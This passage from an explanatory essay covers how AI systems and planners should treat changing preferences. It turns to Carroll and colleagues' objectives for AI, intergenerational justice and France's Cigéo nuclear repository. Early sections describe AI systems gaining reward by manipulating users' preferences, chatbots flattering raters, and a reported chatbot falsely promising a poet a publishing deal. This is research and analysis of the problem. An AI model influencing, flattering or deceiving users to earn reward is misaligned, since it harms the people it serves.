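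A defender of this scoring method could say that if the numbers are right, converting Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding the two Bobs' scores assumes both measure satisfaction on the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. The original Bob might also object that he would have reported −1,000 if he had known a later self would outvote him. The converted Bob could then raise his own score, and neither would have a reason to stop.

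Pettigrew's weights protect Bob only partly. If the original Bob gets weight *w* and the later Bob gets 1 − *w*, and each judges the whole course of events, showing conspiracies is worth 100(1 − 2*w*) per step. Doing nothing is worth 10, because the later Bob would still have his original preferences. The system leaves Bob alone if *w* is at least 0.45, however far ahead it plans. But if conversion made him ten times as enthusiastic, so that he scored each showing at +1,000, *w* would have to be at least 0.9. A fixed weight can't protect people from an influence that makes them enthusiastic enough.

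One remedy, among several rules Pettigrew considers, is to score each self's outcomes on a scale from 0 for its worst to 1 for its best. Doing nothing then scores 1, since the only Bob who ever exists gets his best outcome. Converting him scores 1 − *w*, so the rule favors leaving him alone whenever *w* is positive. However, it treats a mild preference and a desperate one as equally strong.

Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples has the same rewards as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of them and wants them to continue. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana. If they are right about both, no formula that uses only the rewards can be right in both cases, because the rewards are identical. The difference must depend on something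 the model leaves out, such as whether false claims or exercise changed the person's preferences.

### The reluctant poet and the eight objectives

An AI that counts only what a person wanted at the start can leave them in a life they come to dislike. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Derek, a character adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he knows it may not make him happy, and left to himself he never pursues it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would then dislike the life and score each step of it at −10. An assistant that serves Derek's original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. It would do the same even if the later Derek scored each step at −1,000, because it doesn't count his later scores.

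Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI might have when people can change. The table gives the best policy under each objective for Bob and for Derek.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, for that moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to satisfy |
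| Final reward | The person at the end, for everything | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for everything | Leaves him alone, but keeps him converted if he starts that way | Encourages him | Lock-in, and possible misery for the later self |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at each moment without the AI | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Cannot aim for better than the natural course, and may still influence her |
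| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the AI may not alter how her preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone unless he is already converted | Encourages him | Ignores later harm and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One outlook that the designer selects as correct | Depends on the outlook | Depends on the outlook | Somebody has to select it |
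| ParetoUD | Every outlook she could reach, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Several of these are close to what developers already do. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time resemble the real-time objective, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which resembles final reward because the rater judges after reading. Carroll and colleagues suggest this helps explain why chatbots flatter people, since winning over the rater is one way to earn a good rating. An AI that learns a user's preferences once and then serves them for years would be maximising initial reward.

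Initial reward is also the objective most likely to produce *lock-in*, where present preferences or arrangements become very hard to change. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants. If he later drifts back to his old views by chance, the best policy under this objective is to make him a conspiracy theorist again. Relearning his preferences every year may not help, because he will keep asking for conspiracies as long as the system keeps him converted.

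Carroll and colleagues also describe how lock-in could arise without persuasion. In a cooperative cooking game, a person and a robot put onions in pots and carry finished soups to a counter. The person likes carrying soups, but doing either task makes her enjoy it more. A robot that maximises her initial reward has a reason to block her from ever picking up an onion, in case she finds that she likes it. A robot that maximises real-time reward gains by blocking the plates until she gives in and handles onions, because each soup takes three onions and a person who loves handling them has more chances to enjoy herself.

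### Planning further ahead makes influence pay

In Bob's table, influence becomes worthwhile as the system plans for more steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their theorem covers a person with two possible outlooks, where the AI can switch her from the first to the second once and for good. If it plans far enough ahead, an AI that maximises real-time reward will switch her whenever the average reward per step it could earn in the long run after the switch, judged by the new outlook, is higher by any fixed margin than the best average it could earn without ever switching her, judged by the old one.

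The reason is that the loss from influencing someone comes once, while the gain comes at every later step. Bob isn't strictly covered, because he can change back, but the arithmetic is similar. Compared with doing nothing, converting him loses 110 at the first step and gains 90 at each later step, so two later steps are enough to make up the loss. If the gain were only 1 per step, the system would need 111 later steps to come out ahead. An AI that manages someone's pension for forty years can therefore have a reason to influence her that an AI ordering her groceries lacks.

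Shorter planning removes some of these incentives but adds others. In another example, a recommender can offer news or clickbait. Clickbait brings a higher immediate reward but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers her later rewards. A system that considers only the next step always shows clickbait to a user who still trusts it, while one that plans further ahead shows news until its final step. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer planning. Limiting how far an AI looks ahead also makes it less useful for a pension or a town plan, where most of the benefit comes late.

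### Objectives that permit only inaction

The two objectives that leave both Bob and Derek alone do so by making the AI very cautious. One of them, constrained real-time reward, forbids the AI from making the person's preferences develop differently than they would have without it. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the best policy is then to do nothing.

ParetoUD, their own proposal, does allow influence. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*. A policy qualifies if the person would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing, under every outlook they could reach. The AI then picks a qualifying policy for which no other qualifying policy is better by one outlook and no worse by the rest. In effect, every possible self has a veto. The original Bob vetoes the conspiracies and the tired Diana vetoes the nudges, so the AI does nothing in both cases, which looks like a loss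 for Diana.

ParetoUD can also be too permissive. In another example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI could make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. The original Charlie scores the result at 0, up from −1, because he wanted two units. The anxious Charlie scores it at −5, but he would score one unit even lower, so he doesn't veto the plan either. The veto depends only on how each outlook compares the outcomes, not on whether it is good for Charlie to become anxious. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model can't directly express a person's preferences about their own future preferences, and suggest adding a way to do so.

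They conclude that designers must choose between adding value cautiously, at the risk of doing very little, and making contestable judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They remain hopeful because people help friends whose preferences change all the time, and usually do so acceptably without a theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and drop preferences as the target. They want a general-purpose assistant to follow standards for a good assistant that the people it affects would negotiate. Such standards could treat Bob and Diana differently, since "don't spread falsehoods" and "encourage people in healthy habits they have asked for" depend on facts that the rewards leave out. But the negotiators would still have to decide what a good assistant does for Derek, and their own views will change too. An assistant could also try to protect people's range of choice without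 deciding which of their selves to serve.

### How influence can make a forecast look good

Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI may make people easier to satisfy. A related danger, which mean reversion illustrates, is that it makes them easier to predict. When a tenth of any deviation disappeared each year, the spread of the town's forecast levelled off at about 4.6. Suppose residents get their local news and advice from an AI that keeps steering them back to what they usually like, so half of any deviation disappears each year. With the same yearly shocks, the spread levels off at about 2.3. The forecast is twice as precise only because residents explore less, though from the outside they would look just like people with settled views.

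Whether an AI gains from narrowing the spread depends on how its designers score it. The random-walk forecast for year 30 has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 11. Suppose the town must commit today, and the AI could cut the standard deviation to 4 without moving the mean. An AI scored on expected value would gain nothing from this, though it would gain by raising the mean, for example by persuading residents to like flats. An AI scored on how often residents end up with the land use they prefer would gain, because the chance that they prefer open land would fall from 39% to 23%. An AI scored on the accuracy of its forecasts would gain even more, since its expected squared error would fall from 121 to 16. Scoring forecasts for accuracy is harmless as long as the forecaster cannot influence the people whose preferences it predicts.

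An auditor who wants to catch this needs to know how people would have changed without the AI. Carroll and colleagues likewise compare a policy with an AI that does nothing to decide whether the policy counts as influence. A company with millions of users could estimate the difference by switching the feature off for a random sample and comparing the two groups some years later. A town has no such comparison group, and it may not be clear what "doing nothing" means there, since leaving the site as a meadow also shapes the children who grow up beside it. Carroll and colleagues have the same problem with the recommender, which has to show users something. They treat news as the default and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

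### Signs of influence in practice

Ji retells a case that a journalist reported in 2025. A security guard in Guangdong, who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems, spent months discussing them with a chatbot. It praised the poems, then promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and 30% of royalties. It told him where in his town to meet an agent, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

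The story resembles Derek's, but it is weaker evidence of influence on preferences than it first appears, because the guard already wanted to write. The chatbot changed his beliefs about his prospects, and he changed his plans as a result. Carroll and colleagues' "cognitive state" includes beliefs, so their model would count this as influence, though they think it odd to call a change of belief a change in what someone wants. The distinction matters in practice because learning the truth can undo a false belief but may not undo an acquired taste. The story is also a single case, so it can't show how often such things happen.

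Ji also borrows a distinction from Ullmann-Margalit that helps in judging influence. A person *opts* for a new life when she faces the decision as her own, *converts* when something overrides her agency and moves her to new values, and *drifts* (in a different sense from the earlier one) when she ends up there through inertia. Someone may drift into a life she enjoys, so these terms don't describe how well things turn out. Ji worries that AI advice can make converting or drifting look like opting. For example, a user might accept a ranked list of careers without her or anyone else noticing that the ranking largely determined her choice.

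Broader evidence also suggests that preferences can be influenced, although much of it comes from studies without AI. *Constructive Alignment* reviews experiments in which people who chose between options came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happened most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If the same is true of choices people make with an AI's help, influence will be easiest where forecasts are vaguest, because an AI can most easily create a preference in someone who hasn't yet formed one.

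Asking people what they want can also influence them. The same review describes the finding that people look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. An AI that regularly asks a user about her plans will affect her answers by how it words the questions. It should still ask, because otherwise it would have to guess, but it should vary the wording and check whether her answer stays the same.

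### Telling a change of mind from an inconsistent answer

An AI has to establish that a person's preference has changed before it can decide how much weight the new one deserves. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how people's moral choices vary over a couple of weeks. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as how many years of life they stood to gain, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed every attention check and completed at least three of the five sessions.

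On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were more evenly divided. People who considered more features were less consistent, as were those who took longer to answer, though to a smaller extent. This suggests that some of the inconsistency comes from weighing a hard choice rather than from carelessness.

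Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how closely each person's models agreed across sessions. Agreement was slightly lower when the sessions were further apart (correlation −0.12). They then split people at the median on how consistent their repeated answers were and on how stable their models were. The 147 people with consistent answers and stable models, and the 49 with consistent answers but unstable models, relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 55 with inconsistent answers but stable models kept using many features in much the same way. The remaining 153, who had inconsistent answers and unstable models, kept changing how much each feature mattered to them.

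These differences affected how well AI could predict people. One kind of neural network, trained separately on each person's choices, was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the unsteady group than for the steady one. For the unsteady group, it also tended to make more errors the more questions people had answered since training. This increase was clear when the network was trained on the first, third or fourth session, and fell just short of statistical significance for the second.

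None of this shows which changes were real. Someone who uses fewer features by the fifth session may be tired and making less effort, in which case an AI should go by her earlier answers. Or she may have worked out what matters to her, in which case it should go by the later ones. Her choices would look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues conclude that an AI needs to know people's reasons as well as their choices.

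Researchers could still learn more from the choices themselves. Suppose someone sees the same pair of patients ten times and picks A six times and B four times. Her stability score is 60% whether the four Bs are scattered or all come at the end, yet only the second pattern looks like a change of mind. People are unlikely to change their values between two answers in one sitting, so disagreement within a session gives a rough measure of noise. If answers from different sessions disagree more often than that, the excess may reflect real change. The stability score combines both kinds of disagreement. The study also lasted at most two weeks and used hypothetical cases, so it provides little evidence about how moral views change over the years that a hospital might use such a system.

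Alice's assistant could handle her rule against unhealthy food better if it had recorded her reason for the rule. If it knew she had been worried about her health, it could ask whether she still was. "My doctor says I'm fine" would be grounds for dropping the rule, while "I've had a long day" would suggest a craving. The assistant would also need to record what it had told her. If she stopped worrying because it had spent months reassuring her, it partly caused her new preference, and it should not treat her satisfaction as proof that it forecast her preferences correctly.

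## What is owed to later generations whose wants are unknown?

Unlike Alice, people who are not yet born cannot object to a decision before it reaches them.

Arguments about later generations often concern how much weight their welfare deserves. Ignorance of their tastes would remain a problem even if everyone agreed to give it full weight, and even if engineers could predict every physical effect of a plan. Suppose a town knows exactly which species a new estate will displace and how many people it will house in 2120. It still doesn't know whether those people will think the exchange was worth it. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, point out that later generations may value nature more than people do now, or may live in a more artificial world and be pleased with it. (Their formal model shows that this uncertainty doesn't always justify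 conserving more.)

A planner still knows a good deal about what would harm people in 2120, though much less about what would please them. The political philosopher Brian Barry remarked in 1977 that our descendants' tastes are unlikely to include a desire for skin cancer or soil erosion.

### Leaving a general capacity

In a 1991 lecture, the economist Robert Solow rejected the idea that sustainability requires each generation to leave the world as it found it. He thought this was impossible and also undesirable, since he doubted he would be better off if he had found America exactly as the Iroquois left it. He argued that a generation can't set aside the particular things its successors will want, because it doesn't know what they will want. It can only leave them the capacity to be as well off as people are now, in whatever way they choose. That capacity includes machines and knowledge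 as well as forests and minerals. In a later lecture, *Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, Solow described the duty as preserving productive capacity indefinitely, which allows a society to use up a resource if it puts something else in its place.

In principle, a planner can calculate whether a project meets this standard. Give each kind of asset a price that reflects how much one more unit adds to well-being, now and later. With two kinds of asset, capacity does not fall if

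(price of built assets × change in built assets) + (price of natural assets × change in natural assets) ≥ 0

Suppose a town builds a school worth £6 million over a meadow worth £5 million. The net change is +£1 million, so the town passes Solow's test. But the £5 million reflects what people would pay for the meadow today. If the people of 2120 would value the meadow at £9 million and the school at £6 million, the net change is −£3 million. Solow hoped to avoid forecasting tastes, but his rule still requires it, because the value of each asset depends on those tastes. The rule does make the forecast easier, because a planner who leaves a broad mix of assets can be wrong about several of them and still be roughly right about the total.

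### Assets that nothing can replace

Solow's rule also depends on whether one asset can replace another. Suppose a society has *K* built assets and *N* natural assets, both starting at 100. If output is √(*K* × *N*), the society can halve *N* and keep output at 100 by doubling *K*. But if output is the smaller of *K* and *N*, halving *N* cuts output to 50 no matter how much the society builds.

Fishing is closer to the second formula. The economist Herman Daly, replying alongside Jacobs and Skolimowski to a critic of sustainable development in 1995, wrote that a fishing fleet is worthless to people who inherit no fish. Like Solow, he didn't claim to know what later generations would want. He called their welfare "beyond our control and fundamentally none of our business", since they can make themselves miserable with whatever they inherit. He agreed that the duty is to pass on a capacity,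 but he thought natural assets now limited that capacity, so each generation must leave a minimum stock of them. Whether other things can replace natural assets is largely a question of technology and ecology, and evidence can settle some of it. For example, kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps, but the ozone layer has no known replacement.

Other assets are irreplaceable because people value the thing itself. Beltratti and colleagues doubt that any other goods could make up for the loss of Amazonia. Solow accepted that a few unique places, such as Yosemite, deserve preservation for their own sake, but he argued that nobody could preserve everything on those grounds. Someone therefore has to choose what to preserve, and can only use today's tastes to do so.

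### Opportunities, options and needs

In *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice* (1997), Barry argued that later people should have the opportunity to live good lives by their own standards, and that the lives open to them should include ones that people today would consider good. He didn't think the aim should be to satisfy their wants, since people can learn to want whatever they have. Nobody chooses when to be born, so a generation that inherits fewer opportunities has a fair complaint. In earlier work on energy, Barry argued that a generation could burn oil if it left enough technology and capital to make up for the lost opportunities.

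Opportunities are harder to count than houses because building on the meadow closes off some ways of living and opens others, and a planner has to judge which of them matter. Under Barry's standard, she at least has to look for ways of life that the plan would end, which a sum of asset values might not include.

The lawyer Edith Brown Weiss held that no acceptable principle should require one generation to predict another's values. In *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989) she compared the planet to a trust that each generation inherits, benefits from and looks after for later ones. Each generation should conserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources, pass on the planet in no worse condition overall, and give its own members fair access to what they have inherited. She calls the first of these duties conserving options, and argues that more varied resources give later people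 more ways to pursue their own goals. But almost any building project removes some options and adds others, so a planner still has to decide how much variety is enough.

Accounts based on basic needs require the least foresight, because people in 2120 will need clean water and shelter whatever else they want. In 1987 the Brundtland Commission, a United Nations body, defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising later generations' ability to meet theirs. The economist Howarth finds much the same idea in the work of Gifford Pinchot, an American forester, from 1910. But these accounts set only a minimum. A generation could meet it and still leave its healthy, well-housed successors no wild land.

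A planner deciding whether to build on the meadow would reach different answers under these accounts.

| Account | What the planner protects | When she may build on the meadow | What she still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solow | Total capacity to produce well-being | When the town replaces it with something of equal value | What later people will accept as a replacement |
| Daly | A minimum stock of natural assets | When enough natural land remains | Where the minimum lies |
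| Barry | The range of good lives open to later people | When residents can still live a life close to nature | Which ways of life matter |
| Brown Weiss | Diversity, quality and access | When the area has many similar meadows | How much diversity is enough |
| Basic needs | Water, food, shelter and health | When it serves no vital purpose, such as preventing floods | Future climate and technology |

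The choice between the accounts matters most when a decision depends on taste. If the meadow lay over the town's only source of drinking water, the accounts would largely agree.

### People who would not otherwise exist

The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that our choices also affect who later people will be. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so a child conceived a month later would have been someone else. A large project changes where people work and whom they meet. After several generations, nearly everyone in the area may be someone who would not have existed without the project.

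In a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a community picks a cheap energy policy and buries the nuclear waste where earthquakes are impossible for the next few centuries. Much later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people. Their lives, though cut short, were worth living. They would never have been born under the safer policy, so the cheap policy was not worse for any of them. If a choice can be wrong only when it is worse for someone, the community did nothing wrong. This is the *non-identity problem*. Parfit thought the policy was clearly objectionable and rejected the premise that a wrong choice must be worse for someone.

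Parfit proposed instead that we compare outcomes without asking whether the same people appear in both. If the same number of people will live either way, the worse outcome is the one in which people are worse off. A planner can apply this rule without knowing who will live in the town in 2120, by comparing how well off its residents would be under each plan. The rule doesn't cover plans that lead to different numbers of people, as flats and a meadow may well do. Parfit looked for a principle that would cover such cases, but said he had not found one.

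Another reply is that one person can wrong another without leaving him worse off. In an example from the philosopher James Woodward, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes. The refusal wronged him even though it saved his life. Likewise, a community that exposes people to radiation may violate their rights even though they would not have existed without its policy. This reply fits well with an account based on needs, but it gives no grounds for complaint to people who are merely less well off than others would have been.

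Brown Weiss answers that the rights belong to each generation as a group, whoever its members turn out to be. A sceptic may doubt that a group can be wronged if none of its members is, but people often accept duties to whoever ends up in a given position. For example, a builder who puts up an unsafe school can't defend himself by saying that he didn't know which children would attend.

The problem is worse for a planner who relies only on preference forecasts, because the residents who would approve of the estate and those who would approve of the meadow are different people. The planner needs some standard besides satisfaction, such as health or the range of opportunities.

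### Tastes that suit what is left

A generation might excuse destroying something by expecting that its successors won't miss it. In *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?* (1973), the planner Martin Krieger argued that people learn to want rare natural places and that society could teach them to want other things. Barry imagined people strolling happily among plastic trees and electronic birds, and thought something horrible would have happened to them. People's expectations can also change without anyone intending it. The marine biologist Daniel Pauly observed in 1995 that each generation of fisheries scientists tends to treat the fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal, so a long decline looks small to everyone.

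When a generation has shaped the tastes of later people, their approval is weak evidence that it chose well. The same is true of Bob's satisfaction after an AI system turned him into a conspiracy theorist.

The best reply is that nobody can avoid shaping later tastes, since even preserving a meadow shapes them. So shaping tastes isn't enough to rule out a plan, but a planner can refuse to count tastes that have adapted to it in its favour. She can ask whether the plan would still be acceptable if later people kept something like today's tastes, which is close to what Barry requires. It is also harder to turn flats back into a meadow than to build on a meadow later, so people who inherit the flats have little chance to find out whether they would have preferred the meadow.

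### Sealing nuclear waste or keeping it within reach

France plans to bury its most dangerous radioactive waste in clay about 500 metres below ground near Bure, in the north-east. The national waste agency, Andra, designed the site, Cigéo, to hold 83,000 cubic metres. According to Andra's cost-benefit study, *Évaluation socioéconomique du projet global Cigéo* (2020), the two categories of waste intended for it make up about 3% of the country's radioactive waste by volume but contain 99.8% of the radioactivity. Some of that radioactivity will last several hundred thousand years.

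We can justify sealing the site with almost no forecast of what later generations will want, because they will presumably want to avoid radiation. After closure, the clay should contain the waste with nobody looking after it. Waste in surface stores needs guards, repairs and new buildings indefinitely, and the people paying for them will not have used the electricity.

Andra compared building Cigéo with postponing it to look for something better, which could end in renewing the surface stores for ever. The study covered a stable society and one whose institutions decay, each at three discount rates. Cigéo did better in four of the six combinations, and postponement was cheaper in the other two, the stable society at the middle and high rates. But Andra calculated that, given a 10% chance of decay, even someone using those rates should build Cigéo if they value permanent safety at €7.9 billion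 or more, about €118 per inhabitant. Andra has an interest in the result because Cigéo is its own project, and the study used an old cost estimate of €25 billion. In adding a value for permanent safety, Andra also assumes that later societies will want it as much as people do today, which is a fairly safe forecast of their preferences.

The case for keeping the waste retrievable is that later people may discover a fault in the site, invent a better treatment or want the contents. French law already depends on guesses about later uses. It counts a radioactive substance as a "material" if someone plans or envisages a use for it, and as "waste" if nobody does, as Amblard and Salmon (2026) explain in *L’évaluation de la demande d’autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo*, a report for the French parliament. France classes 324,000 tonnes of depleted uranium as material, but the authorities could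 reclassify it as waste if the hoped-for uses never arise.

Keeping that choice open makes the site less safe. Amblard and Salmon report that the clay tends to squeeze the storage cells, which must withstand this for more than a century. The waste containers will corrode on the outside, and moving them exposes workers to radiation and risks drops, fires or explosions. Each step towards closure makes the site safer if left unattended but makes the waste harder to retrieve. The experts they heard generally regard the operating period, which could last 150 years, as the most dangerous phase. A right to retrieve the waste is also useful only to people who know it is there, and international experts cautiously assume that knowledge of a site could be lost as early as 500 years after closure.

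### France's hundred-year rule

A 2016 law requires Cigéo to be reversible. *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC* (2023), a ruling by France's constitutional court, reproduces the law's definition, which says that successive generations must be able either to continue building and operating the site in stages or to reconsider earlier choices and manage the waste differently. Andra must build gradually, keep the design adaptable and be able to retrieve packages. During a pilot phase, every package must remain easy to retrieve, and Andra must practise retrieving some. Reviews of reversibility take place at least every five years. The government's authorisation will set how long the site must stay reversible, with a minimum of 100 years, and only a new law can permit final closure.

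Environmental groups told the court that the site could damage later generations' water, and that a 100-year guarantee leaves those generations unable to undo the choice. The court agreed that the site could cause serious and lasting harm. It held that when parliament permits such a risk, it must protect later generations' ability to meet their own needs and preserve their freedom of choice. It still upheld the law because of these safeguards, and because parliament had also wanted to avoid leaving the whole burden to later generations.

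The objectors are right that only the first few generations will have this choice. However, 100 years is a minimum, and a later parliament could refuse to close the site. Keeping it open for thousands of years would require each generation to maintain it to preserve a choice that its successors might never use. Sealing it eventually protects the health of distant people, who today's planners can be confident will want to be healthy, but it removes choices that the planners know very little about. That seems reasonable if the clay performs as expected, and engineers have time to check before the site closes.

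Reports of the latest official cost differ. Amblard and Salmon say the government set it at €37 billion in 2026, up from €25 billion in 2016, while Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation de création* (2026) gives €33.36 billion. A director at the nuclear company Orano told Amblard and Salmon that the rise was only 15% after inflation. These totals cover the whole project, so they don't show how much reversibility adds. The companies and public bodies that produce the waste, chiefly the electricity company EDF, pay for the project.

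The government has not yet authorised construction. A public inquiry received 3,166 contributions before closing on 16 July 2026, and in August its commission gave a favourable opinion with two reservations, according to nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026). Yaktu reports that the commission wants parliament to have more control over the pilot phase and the reviews of reversibility. Amblard and Salmon thought authorisation might come in 2027, though France's environmental authority had expected it in 2028. If it comes, the first waste would go underground around 2050 and the first high-level waste around 2080. On 22 October 2026, Finland's authorities cleared a deep repository to operate, the first in the world to be cleared, according to Andra's *Finlande* (2026).

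### The International Court of Justice on later generations

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. It described present generations as trustees who should preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on, which is close to Brown Weiss's idea of a trust. The Court treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting the law, which appears under "Other principles" in the text published by the United Nations, separate from climate treaties and the customary duties to prevent significant environmental harm and to cooperate.

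An advocacy group's commentary, *What the ICJ’s historic climate advisory opinion means for intergenerational justice* (2025), describes the opinion as turning an ethical aspiration into a legal requirement. That is a fair description of the duties to prevent harm and cooperate, which bind states. But the opinion is not binding, and a principle of interpretation doesn't give later generations a separate right that they, or anyone acting for them, could enforce.

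The Court could reach its conclusions without predicting tastes, because dignified living conditions are close to basic needs. A coastal state can infer from the opinion that it should consider later residents' safety from flooding. But if a sea wall and a restored salt marsh would protect those residents equally well, the state cannot tell from the opinion which they would rather live beside.

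## When does a wider forecast make it worth keeping a choice open?

People often argue that a forest or coastline should be preserved because later generations may value it more than people do now. Beltratti and colleagues built a model to test this argument. In its basic form, if a possible fall in how much people value a resource balances a possible rise, the best rate of using it up is the same as if tastes never changed, however large the possible swings are.

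### Why doubt about tastes can leave a plan unchanged

The model has a fixed stock of a resource such as oil. Society uses an amount cₜ at each moment and gets utility u(cₜ) from it, with each extra barrel adding less than the one before. It discounts later utility at a constant rate. At some unknown date T, tastes change once, permanently. With probability q, any given amount of oil then gives 1 + α times as much utility as before, and with probability 1 − q it gives 1 − β times as much.

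The proof compares this society with one whose tastes never change.

1. Let W(S) be the most utility, discounted to date T, that people with unchanged tastes could get from a remaining stock S.
2. A change in tastes multiplies the utility of every possible plan for that stock by the same number. The best plan therefore stays the best, and is now worth (1 + α)W(S) or (1 − β)W(S).
3. Before anyone knows which change will come, the expected value of the remaining stock is ΓW(S), where Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β).
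4. If the rise and the fall balance, Γ is 1 and the stock is worth W(S), just as it is to the society with unchanging tastes. This holds for every date T, so the two societies face the same problem and should use oil at the same rate.

Suppose a planner has 100 barrels to divide between today and later. Using c barrels is worth √c today and either 1.5√c or 0.5√c later, at even odds. The average multiplier is 1, so she maximises √c + √(100 − c) and uses 50 barrels today. If the chance of the higher multiplier rises to 70%, the average becomes 1.2 and she should use only about 41. She would use the same amount if she knew the multiplier would be 1.2, so all of the extra saving comes from the expected rise in tastes.

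The result assumes that the planner dislikes risk in the amount of oil people get but is neutral about which tastes will prevail, because she averages utility across them. Dropping that neutrality doesn't necessarily help the conservationist. If the planner especially wants to avoid outcomes with little total utility, she should use more than 50 barrels today, since in the worst outcome her successors get little utility from whatever she leaves them.

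Another reason the doubt makes no difference is that later people will use up the oil at the same pace whatever their tastes turn out to be. Learning their tastes would not change anyone's decision, so there is nothing to gain by waiting to learn them.

This no longer holds when people value the stock itself, as with a forest. In a second version of the model, people get utility both from what they use and from what is still standing, and only the value of the standing stock is uncertain. Society should then stop cutting when keeping one more square kilometre forever is worth as much as felling it. If felling the first square kilometre is worth 10 and keeping the last of S square kilometres forever is worth 600/S, the right amount to keep is 60 square kilometres. That amount rises to 90 if people come to value standing forest 50% more, and falls to 30 if they come to value it 50% less.

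Beltratti and colleagues prove that a society still in doubt should stop cutting somewhere between those two extremes, and that it may keep more or less than 60. When a rise in valuation is unlikely, it should keep less, because its successors will probably want to fell more anyway and spreading the felling out is better than rushing it. They also suspected, but could not prove, that being able to fell the surplus later favours caution now.

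Their paper concludes that option value is positive only if people believe that later generations will, on average, care more. This is true for the oil but not in general. In the forest, later generations would act differently depending on their tastes, and they can fell trees that an earlier generation kept but can't restore an old forest that it felled.

### A premium for keeping the option

In 1964, Burton Weisbrod introduced to environmental economics the idea that an option has a value of its own. He asked whether someone who might one day want to visit a park would pay more to keep it open than her visits are worth on average. Economists called the extra amount option value and spent two decades trying to establish whether it was positive. Graham-Tomasi (1985) reports in *A Time-Sequenced Approach to the Analysis of Option Value* that they generally conceded it can be positive or negative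 when preferences are uncertain.

A pound may matter more to a person in some circumstances than in others. Suppose there is an even chance that a woman will want to use the park, which would then be worth £100 to her and otherwise nothing, so its average value is £50. If she will want the park only when she is well off, and a pound then matters half as much to her as when she is hard up, she should pay at most about £33 today, whether or not she ends up wanting it. If she will want it only when she is hard up, she should pay at most about £67. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, derives a general formula in which the premium depends on how the benefit varies with the value of an extra pound and on how much the person dislikes risk.

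Nobody in this example learns anything before deciding. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, added learning, as did the economist Claude Henry in the same year. The imaginary town illustrates what they proved. Suppose that homes built now would be worth £1 million more to residents than the meadow over the next ten years, and that *D*, which has a mean of 3, is how much more residents will value housing than open land after that, in millions of pounds. Building now is worth 1 + 3 = 4. A planner who ignores the chance to learn expects that if she waits, she will build in year 10, which is worth only 3, so she builds now. But if she waits and finds that residents prefer the meadow, she can keep it, and this possibility raises the value of waiting to 4.30.

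This holds for any forecast, because the average of "the better of *D* and 0" can't be less than the average of *D*, or less than 0. Taking account of future knowledge can therefore raise the value of waiting but not the value of an irreversible step, so it can change the decision from building to waiting but never the reverse. Maler and Fisher (2006) write in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* that a planner who maximises expected value without allowing for learning will choose the irreversible action too often.

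Arrow and Fisher called the gain quasi-option value, to distinguish it from Weisbrod's premium, while Henry called it option value. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, define it as the gain from being able to learn about benefits that development would rule out. Their example is Yellowstone, where a power company could use the underground heat that drives the geysers. A country that protects the geysers by law can later repeal the law and build power stations, but building them would eventually destroy the geysers permanently.

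Fisher and Hanemann (1986) stress in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* that the gain from keeping a choice open doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk. In their example, a society that cleans up a lake can go back to polluting if it learns that later generations don't care about the lake, but if it lets the lake die and then learns that they do care, it is too late. Some knowledge of what later generations value arrives without research, because people can judge a generation's values more accurately as its time approaches.

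### Deciding how much to build

The proof is this simple only for a yes-or-no choice, or when each extra unit of development brings the same benefit. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein showed that in other cases, such as a town choosing how many homes to build, the prospect of learning can lead to either more or less development today.

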